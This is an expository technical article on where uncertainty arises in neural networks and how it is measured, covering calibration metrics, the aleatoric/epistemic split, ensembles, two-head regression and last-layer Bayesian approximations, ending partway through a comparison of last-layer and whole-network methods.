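# Sources of Uncertainty in Deep Learning Systems and How to Locate Them in the Architecture

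## Where uncertainty can enter a neural network's prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network then takes a new input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and computes a probability for each possible output, such as each animal on a list or each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A prediction is uncertain when more than one output is plausible or when there is reason to doubt the computed probabilities. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to measure this uncertainty so that, for example, a hospital can send scans with uncertain predictions to a radiologist.

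The usual classification divides uncertainty into aleatoric (the same input can have different correct outputs) and epistemic (knowledge of the right model is limited). In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider this too crude for language models because it does not show developers which component to examine. They instead sort uncertainty by where it arises: in the input, the parameters, the probabilities over tokens, or decoding, the step that turns those probabilities into text. The remedy depends on the source. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) matches ambiguous prompts with clarifying questions, gaps in knowledge with document retrieval or more training data, and random decoding with different sampling settings.

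### From training data to a served answer

Some uncertainty is in the data before the network exists. *A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2023) describes a training example as a measurement and a label that both derive from one real situation, such as a picture of a bird and the word "bird". The camera can lose detail, and the annotator can choose the wrong word. A measurement can also contain too little information to determine the label. If a city and a forest give nearly the same temperature reading, no amount of training will let a network tell them apart by temperature alone.

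These errors affect the network's weights, and randomness in training adds another source of uncertainty. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and the resulting networks can make different predictions for the same input.

Uncertainty can also enter when a new input resembles nothing in the training data. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Even if the picture is sharp, the network can only divide its probability between "cat" and "dog".

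The forward pass then computes output scores from the input. With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, most networks always give the same result for the same input, so this stage mainly passes on uncertainty from earlier stages. The forward pass can be unstable in mixture-of-experts models, where a small network called a router picks which expert sub-networks process each token. When two experts score almost equally, a tiny change in the token's representation can send it through different weights.

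The forward pass ends in logits, one raw score z for each possible output. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the confidence in the top answer drops. The scale of the logits can therefore cause errors at this stage. If the logits are too large, the network's confidence is higher than its accuracy justifies. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that deeper networks tend to be overconfident in this way.

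Entropy condenses such a distribution into one number, in bits:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability and greatest when all outputs are equally likely. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 1.58 bits for three equally likely options. The three probabilities above have an entropy of 1.20 bits before the halving and 1.47 bits after it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that entropy can be calculated without the correct answer. This makes it convenient on a running system, but it also means that entropy alone cannot show whether the spread is justified.

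The system then has to choose an output. An image classifier normally returns the most probable class. Language-model software often draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same input, weights and probabilities can therefore produce different texts, and one poor draw changes the input to every later step. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* describes a model that sometimes returns a wrong name, "Ted Cassidy", when random sampling is on.

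Ou and colleagues write the whole prediction process as y = f(P(x, θ)), where x is the input, θ the weights, P the token probabilities and f the decoding step. The formula does not account for the machine that runs the computation. On a shared server, rounding errors can depend on which other requests are processed at the same time, so two identical requests may produce slightly different logits.

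### The parts of a transformer

Language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, treats it as a shared channel, which components read from and write back to by addition:

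stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is the token's initial representation plus everything the layers added to it. Researchers can study or remove individual terms of this sum.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the positions it can read and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. The weights come from their own softmax, so they too sum to one and have an entropy. This entropy is low when the head puts nearly all its weight on one earlier word and high when it spreads the weight thinly over fifty.

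Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Each layer expands the token's vector into a much larger set of values, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and projects the result back to the original size. Researchers associate these layers with transforming features and retrieving facts.

Normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale before a component uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves it out of the equations because, for a fixed input, it is close to multiplication by a single number, apart from terms that neighbouring components can absorb. That number affects confidence because it scales the logits together at the end of the network, as the example of halved logits above shows.

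The unembedding matrix produces the logits. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the product of its row with the final normalised vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the last step as

p = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the residual stream after the last layer, LN is normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix.

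### Entry points, readout points and control points

The location of a network's uncertainty can mean three things. An entry point is a place in the data, network or server where variation enters the computation. A readout point is a place where an observer can measure uncertainty, whether or not it arose there. A control point is a component that changes the model's confidence when it is altered.

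When a photograph of a dog is blurred, uncertainty enters with the image, before the network computes anything. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four image classifiers of the time on five kinds of distortion and found them particularly susceptible to blur and noise.

Blur in an input image also affects the network's hidden layers. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compares the activations (intermediate values) that real and generated images produce in convolutional networks, a common type of image model. Medium blur on real photographs shifted the hidden-layer activations in a similar way to image generation, though less strongly. Mild blur did not reproduce the full pattern. A detector attached to a middle layer could plausibly pick up medium blur.

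If a component in the final layer halves the logits, as in the earlier example, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Removing the component raises the probability back to 0.67, but the photograph is still just as blurred, and the detector in the middle layer gives the same reading because it is upstream of the change. An engineer who found only the final-layer component and took it for the source of the uncertainty would change the output's confidence without addressing the blur.

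Researchers usually examine a readout point with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label for each input (blurred or sharp, answered rightly or wrongly) from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the layer holds the information in readable form, but this does not show that the network uses the information or even had to compute it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes at 21 depths in Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree. For factual questions, most probes became informative just 5% of the way through the network. But in 9 of the 11 factual settings, a classifier given only the question's words matched or beat the probe at the depth where the probe first became informative, so the early signal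 may have reflected little more than the type of question.

Finding a control point requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with something neutral. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the common replacements: zeros, the component's average over a dataset, or its activation on a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Setting a component to zero may therefore not amount to removing its contribution, so many researchers use the average instead.

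Cirillo and colleagues swapped activations between inputs in a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time. The network had correctly recognised rain. When they replaced the output of the first block's MLP layer with the output recorded for a vacuum cleaner, the vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, which changed the prediction. Swapping the MLP output in the second or third block also changed it. These results are causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide, but they are not yet evidence about confidence specifically, because the swap transfers information about the sound itself. To show that a component controls confidence, an experimenter would want the probabilities to change while the evidence about the input stays the same.

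### Calibration and the ranking of errors

A confidence score, usually the probability of the chosen output, can be judged in two separate ways, one of which is calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a model is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, if a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of a hundred predictions and eighty are correct, it is calibrated at that level.

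Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes five predictions at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0. Each group has weight one half, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

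The other quality is ranking, or whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence. Ties count as half, so chance performance is 0.5 (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). If right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4, the right answer has higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The same calculation works for comparing familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

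A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Each row below shows ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, with ECE calculated on bins 0.2 wide.

| Model | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding its errors because every answer has the same score. Model B is worse because it gives every wrong answer more confidence than every right one. Its ECE is still zero, because all ten predictions fall in one bin and their average confidence, 0.70, matches their accuracy. With bins half as wide, its ECE rises to 0.46. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity to binning among the main weaknesses of ECE. Model C is badly overconfident,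 but a threshold at 0.97 would catch all its mistakes.

Real models show the same split. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence scores on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. The models' verbal statements of confidence, converted to probabilities, had an ECE of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE, 0.070, but about twice the resolution, which measures how far a score separates groups of questions with different accuracy. The verbal scores had a low ECE because they stayed near the overall success rate, much like model A's. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in several open models, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had a high ECE.

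Overconfidence like model C's is the easier of the two faults to repair. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order leaves it unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains. An engineer can therefore lower inflated confidences toward the observed accuracy without making errors harder to detect. Such rescaling doesn't help model A, because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

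## Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with a pair of weather forecasts similar to the following. In the first, a forecaster knows from long records that rain falls on half of all days like tomorrow. This 50% chance is aleatoric uncertainty because it describes the weather. In the second, she puts the chance of rain at 20% but has too little data to trust that figure. Her doubt about the figure is epistemic uncertainty.

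*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the output Y under its true distribution P(Y|x) for a given input x. For classification, the corresponding measure is the entropy of P(Y|x). No model that receives only x can remove this uncertainty. The paper classes all other uncertainty in a prediction as epistemic, including estimation uncertainty, which arises because a finite dataset leaves the weights poorly determined, and model uncertainty, which arises because the chosen family of functions may not contain the true relationship. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same distinction, under which someone who knew P(Y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, even if several classes remained possible.

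Researchers cannot directly observe P(Y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input. A dataset usually has one label per input, which is a single draw from that distribution. Researchers therefore use the predictions of trained networks to estimate both the uncertainty due to noise in the data and the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

The softmax output of one network is not enough to distinguish noise in the data from lack of knowledge. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% probability that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, or the right answer may be definite but unknown to the model. The output has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases.

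Comparing several networks that all fit the training data can help distinguish noise in the data from lack of knowledge. A deep ensemble consists of N networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout gets N predictions from a single network, so it needs one training run instead of N. Dropout switches off a random share of the activations during training. If the engineer leaves it on afterward, each forward pass gives a slightly different prediction.

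Let pᵢ(c) be the probability that member i gives to class c, and q(c) the average over all N members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Because q is itself an average, its entropy can be written as

H(q) = −Σ_c q(c) log₂ q(c) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ(c) log₂ q(c)

Replacing log₂ q(c) with log₂ pᵢ(c) − log₂ [pᵢ(c)/q(c)] splits the sum:

H(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ(c) log₂ [pᵢ(c)/q(c)]

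total = aleatoric estimate + epistemic estimate

The aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. The epistemic estimate is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the members' distributions from q, their average, and measures how far the members are from q. This equals the mutual information between member and class, or the average number of bits by which knowing the member would reduce uncertainty about the predicted class. It is zero when all members predict the same distribution and positive otherwise.

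The table applies the formula to three two-member ensembles whose average is 50%.

| Members' probability of "cast" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In the second row, each member's own entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the members. In the third row, the two members favour opposite answers, yet the formula assigns 88% of the uncertainty to noise because each member is unsure.

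*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead of entropy. With variance, the second row's total of 0.25 splits into 0.0099 for noise and 0.2401 for disagreement.

Researchers also disagree about whether disagreement is the right thing to measure. *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), considers a learner that has ruled out every hypothesis except "certainly yes" and "certainly no". By the formula above, this learner has maximum epistemic uncertainty. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses are still plausible, which makes it close to zero here, since only two are left. A third group measures it by distance from the training data, which the example does not give enough information to determine.

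Both terms of the formula also depend entirely on the networks' outputs. If every member of a cat-and-dog ensemble assigns 0.5 to each class for the earlier picture of a bird, the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

### An output head for noise

When a network predicts a number, such as a price or a temperature, a separate part of its architecture can estimate the data noise. The network's shared layers feed two small final layers, called heads, one for the mean μ(x) and one for the variance σ²(x). Valdenegro-Toro presents this as the standard two-head architecture for estimating aleatoric uncertainty in regression. It suits noise whose size varies with the input, which *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls heteroscedastic.

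The training data contain no variances for the second head to copy. It learns them through the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability density that a Gaussian with this mean and variance gives to the observed y. Without a constant, the loss is

L = ½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

A larger variance lowers the penalty for a large error but raises the logarithmic term. For a fixed mean, the expected loss is lowest when the variance equals the expected squared error:

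σ²(x) = E[(y − μ(x))² | x] = Var(y|x) + (E[y|x] − μ(x))²

The variance head learns the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean, so it learns the noise alone only when the mean is right. If the noise variance is 1 and the mean is off by 2, the head learns a variance of 5, four fifths of which comes from the error in the mean.

Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to curved data. The line misses the curve, so the estimated noise is large, and more data from the same curve will not shrink it. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line could avoid it. Others call it epistemic because a more flexible model could avoid it, and it is also epistemic under the definition of Gruber and colleagues. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that what looks like noise in one model can be explained as structure by a richer one.

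The loss can also keep the predicted mean inaccurate. Its gradient with respect to the mean is (μ(x) − y)/σ²(x), so a large predicted variance weakens the correction. A region that the network fits badly early in training can then continue to look noisy. *HybridFlow* (2025) compared loss functions on three regression datasets and found that estimates of the two uncertainties were tightly coupled under the Gaussian loss. A variant called beta-NLL, which restores some weight to examples with a high predicted variance, only partly separated them.

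Engineers can train an ensemble of two-headed networks to get both estimates:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

In an ensemble where each network predicts a mean and a variance, the variance heads estimate noise in the data, and the spread of the means across networks estimates lack of knowledge. But if all the networks make the same mistake, their means agree, so the spread is near zero and the mistake appears in the variance heads as noise.

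### Wrong labels, poor measurements and missing inputs

Better training can reduce such errors in the estimates. Gruber and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that many problems in real data do not clearly belong to either class.

Wrong labels are one example. Suppose that 90% of the scans with a certain appearance show a fracture, and that annotators give the wrong label 10% of the time in either direction. The share labelled "fracture" is the true share plus the false positives minus the false negatives:

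0.90 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.82

A network trained on these labels will approach 0.82 however many scans it receives. The gap of 0.08 is hard to call aleatoric because it does not come from randomness in the fractures themselves. But more data of the same kind will not close it, though people usually expect more data to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

Poor measurements cause a similar difficulty, because a blurry photograph could have come from several scenes. Gruber and colleagues show that the variance of the outcome given the photograph is the sum of the average variance within each possible scene and the variance of the expected outcome across scenes. A sharper camera would reduce the variance across scenes, but taking more blurry photographs would not. If the world changes after training, this adds an error that no one can detect from the training data.

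The clearest test of the two classes is a missing input variable. Suppose a network predicts a house's daily heating demand from the outdoor temperature. Half of the houses are insulated, but the dataset does not record which. At freezing point, insulated houses use 40 kilowatt-hours on average and the others use 80, with a variance of 25 in each group. With Z standing for insulation, the variance that remains for the network is

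Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x,Z)] + E[(E[Y|x,Z] − E[Y|x])²] = 25 + 400 = 425

With enough data, every member of a two-headed ensemble would predict a mean of 60 and a variance of 425. Because the members would agree, the whole 425 would count as aleatoric. That is correct for this network, since data on another million houses would leave the variance at 425 as long as insulation is missing from the inputs. But most of the variance comes from knowledge the designer lacks, since recording whether each house is insulated would remove 400 of the 425.

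The classification therefore depends on which inputs the designer chose to record. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty can be distinguished only relative to a model and its data. The distinction is still useful within that limit. A high aleatoric estimate is a reason not to collect more of the same data, but it may be a reason to measure something new. In *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) interpret a dominant aleatoric component as a sign that the input omits relevant variables.

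A missing variable can also distort the noise estimate without affecting the mean. If half of the houses were insulated and insulation changed only the spread, with a variance of 25 in insulated houses and 225 in the others, the network would learn a variance of 125 for every house. Its error bars would be too wide for the insulated houses and too narrow for the others.

In a conversation, a chatbot may be able to get missing information by asking for it. Kirchhof and colleagues use the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once, but reducible if it can ask which country the user means, even though the text it has received is the same. They cite a 2020 finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, were ambiguous in ways like this.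 They therefore consider the two classes a poor fit for chatbots. They would keep the terms for other uses, such as choosing which examples to label for training, provided that authors state which definition they mean and how they intend to use the estimate.

### Whether the two estimates differ in practice

Clear definitions don't guarantee that the two estimates measure different things. Some correlation would be natural even between perfect estimates. In linear regression, the variance of a new observation around its prediction is σ²(1 + h), where h depends on the position of the input and shrinks as data accumulate. The noise contributes σ² and the uncertain position of the line contributes σ²h, so noisier data increase both.

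*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tests whether the correlation in image classifiers goes beyond this. It evaluates 19 reimplemented methods on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, produce a distribution over predictions, to which the entropy formula applies. The paper computes the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 when both rank the images in the same order.

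On ImageNet, the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. An engineer who used the epistemic estimate to find unfamiliar images and the aleatoric estimate to find ambiguous ones would have picked largely the same images. The results were similar with a different decomposition formula and with a dataset that had extra epistemic uncertainty added.

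ImageNet itself explains part of the correlation, because it contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks also know less about them. To estimate this part, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators and found correlations of at most 0.45. This may be an underestimate, because annotator disagreement is a rough measure. Even when the researchers used it to test how well methods capture aleatoric uncertainty, almost all the methods reached correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46. Still, the underestimate would have to be very large for ImageNet to explain correlations near 0.99.

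In the same benchmark, an ordinary network's softmax uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15 with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images and had almost no relation to annotator disagreement. However, it had trained on corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The result shows that two estimates can be nearly independent, but not that this pair would work on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

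### Later tests and defences of the split

The true epistemic uncertainty was unknown in the 2024 benchmark. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, which shares an author with the benchmark, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) constructed data for which it can be calculated. They took the inputs from 13 real tables and generated the outputs from random functions with known noise. Because they knew the rules that produced the functions, they could work out which functions remained plausible after a given training sample and how much those functions differed at each input.

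In experiments by Wizgall and colleagues, the true noise and the true spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The estimates of these two quantities had a correlation of 0.36 for an ensemble of neural networks and 0.50 for Monte Carlo dropout. Both are close to the true correlation, and the researchers conclude that the excess correlation is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. The worst method, a form of boosted decision trees, had a correlation of 1.00. The experiments cover only regression on tabular data, so they do not overturn the results for image classifiers.

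Separate estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty were not always accurate. Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true value ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic target included both the error of the network's own prediction and the spread of plausible functions, and every method matched the spread alone better than the combined target. Two-headed ensembles have the same weakness, as described above, because disagreement among their members cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share.

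Another problem with the entropy formula is that the number of ensemble members can limit the epistemic share of the total uncertainty, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose four members of a five-member ensemble are certain of class A and the fifth gives class B a probability of 10%. The total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. The researchers prove that, with two classes, no five predictions with the same total can have a larger epistemic share. In an ensemble of fifty, if 49 members are certain of A and one is certain of B, the averaged prediction is the same, but all 0.14 bits are epistemic.

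Most of the uncertainty measured with a small ensemble of confident networks will therefore appear as noise, whatever its cause. This matters more for large networks, which tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their image classifiers from 4 million to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding ensemble members raised the share. They consider the limit one of several causes of the decline.

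Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, question what the epistemic term measures even with unlimited members. It is only an estimate, based on the model's current probabilities, of how much uncertainty more data would remove, though people often read it as the actual amount. With a coin of unknown bias, for example, the estimate can be far off. If every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first toss, the averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy over all possible biases is 0.72 bits, so the formula gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Unlimited tosses would remove none of the 1 bit if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin has heads on both sides.

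The estimate can still be useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues trained better models when they chose new training examples by mutual information rather than total entropy. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the next example will reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more for this task than the effect of unlimited data.

Other researchers defend the split by changing how the network learns it. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each kind of uncertainty its own head, parameters and training target. The epistemic head learns to predict the model's errors, and the aleatoric head learns how ambiguous the labels are. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without harming the predictions. Low correlation alone is weak evidence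 that the separation works, since Wizgall and colleagues found that the least correlated estimates were not necessarily the most accurate. Stronger evidence is that the aleatoric estimates followed the ambiguity of the labels, while the epistemic estimates responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data.

Ahdritz and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for separating noise in the data from lack of knowledge, but it requires more than one label per input. Suppose two doctors independently judge each X-ray to which the model gives a 50% probability. If the scans are ambiguous, the pairs yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no will be equally common. If each scan has a definite answer that the model cannot determine, the doctors will always agree. With one label per scan, both situations produce half yes and half no, and no method can distinguish them unless it can tell the scans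 apart.

One method trains a model to predict the mixture of cases behind each prediction, such as "all of these scans are ambiguous" or "half are a clear yes and half a clear no". If the predicted mixtures match the real ones, the aleatoric estimate is correct on average over all inputs that receive the same prediction, whatever the data distribution. Two labels per input, such as two doctors' judgments of the same X-ray, are enough when a variance-like measure replaces entropy, while entropy itself may need more. The guarantee does not cover any single scan, and some tasks cannot supply multiple labels because each input has only one outcome, such as a patient's recovery.

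## Uncertainty about the weights, and whether the last layer holds it

Bayesian methods can estimate lack of knowledge from one network instead of an ensemble, by calculating how much its weights could change without spoiling the fit to the training data. Engineers can run this calculation on only some of the layers, so it may also help to locate the uncertainty. Of two papers at the same machine-learning conference in 2026, one finds that running it on only the last layer is enough, and the other finds that this misses uncertainty from earlier layers.

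### From many sets of weights to a spread of predictions

Suppose the last layer of a network computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where the features h₁ and h₂ are the values that the earlier layers pass to it. If h₁ and h₂ are equal in every training example, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum has to be 2, the weight pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) fit equally well. All three predict 2 for a new input with features (1, 1), but they predict 1, 2 and 5 for an input with features (1, 0).

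A network with millions of weights has far more freedom of this kind. Some of it is harmless. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions.

Bayes' rule turns the collection of plausible weights into a probability distribution, called the posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

Here D is the training data, p(D | θ) measures how well the weights θ fit it, and p(θ) is the prior, which describes how plausible the weights were beforehand. A common prior is a Gaussian around zero with precision λ (one divided by the variance). It makes large weights less plausible, so it favours (1, 1) over (5, −3) without ruling out either. The prediction is then an average over the posterior:

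p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This integral has no exact solution for a real network. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ̂. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small, whereas a nearly flat loss gives a large variance.

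The Hessian has one row and one column per weight. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Many engineers therefore apply the approximation only to the last layer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that this works on an already trained network, and that Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that even this minimal treatment reduces overconfidence. According to the survey, the method is limited because a single Gaussian covers only one peak of the posterior and because a last-layer calculation treats the features as certain.

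### The variance of a linearised network

The effect of small weight changes on a prediction follows from linearisation, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + φ(x) · (θ − θ̂)

The vector φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If only the last-layer weights w can vary, the network is f(x) = w · h(x), so its gradient is the feature vector h(x) and the formula is exact.

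Now let the labels have Gaussian noise with variance σ², let rᵢ be the error of the trained network on example i, and write δ for θ − θ̂. With a Gaussian prior of precision λ on δ, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(xᵢ) · δ)² + (λ/2) |δ|²

Differentiating twice with respect to δ gives the Hessian

H = λI + (1/σ²) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

The covariance of the weights is H⁻¹, so the variance of the prediction at x is

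v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x)

Suppose a last layer has two features, a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. Of the training examples, 100 have features (1, 0) and 4 have features (0, 1). The sum in H is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4, and the prior adds 1 to each. A new input with features (1, 0) therefore has a variance of 1/101, or about 0.01, and one with features (0, 1) has a variance of 1/5. The weight on a third feature that no training example activated would keep its prior variance of 1.

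The variance v(x) depends on the training labels only through the trained weights and the assumed noise level. It reflects how many training examples had features similar to those of x. An unfamiliar input can therefore get a low variance if the earlier layers give it familiar features.

When all the weights can vary, φ(x) has two parts, the last-layer features h(x) and the gradient g(x) with respect to all earlier weights. Researchers often work with inner products of these vectors, called kernels, which measure how similar two inputs are to the network. The last layer alone gives the conjugate kernel, and all the weights together give the neural tangent kernel:

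conjugate kernel: k(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′)

neural tangent kernel: k(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) + g(x) · g(x′)

The same variance in kernel form is

v(x) = (1/λ) [k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + λσ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x)]

where k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the training examples, and K contains the similarities among the training examples. For the input (0, 1) above, k(x, x) is 1 and the four similar examples reduce it by 4/5, which again leaves 1/5.

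A network with two weights shows what the earlier layers add. Let f(x) = w·u·x, with trained weights u = 1 in the first layer and w = 2 in the last. At x = 1, the gradient is 1 for the last-layer weight and 2 for the first-layer weight. With n training examples at x = 1 and σ² = λ = 1, the variance is 1/(1 + n) for the last layer alone and 5/(1 + 5n) for both layers.

| Training examples | Last layer only | Both layers |
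|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.238 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

Including the earlier weight always raises the variance, but only slightly when there is plenty of data. The last layer alone would give exactly the same values as both layers if its prior variance were 5 instead of 1. A larger variance from all the weights than from the last layer therefore does not prove that the earlier layers contain separate information about uncertainty.

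### Comparing the last layer with the whole network

Brosse and colleagues tested last-layer methods on classifiers in 2020, and two later works describe their results differently. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that dropout in the final layer alone brought only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of an ensemble. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, cite the same study as showing that a last-layer method performs comparably to a fully Bayesian network.

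Wilson and colleagues compared the two linearised models directly, first in theory. Their measure is the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the training labels before it has seen them. With r for the errors of the mean prediction on n training examples, it is

F = (λ/2) rᵀ(K + λσ²I)⁻¹r + ½ log det(K + λσ²I) − (n/2) log(λ/2π)

The first term penalises a poor fit, and the log-determinant penalises a model that spreads its probability over too many possible functions. A low free energy means the plausible functions resemble the data, so their spread should be a better guide to uncertainty.

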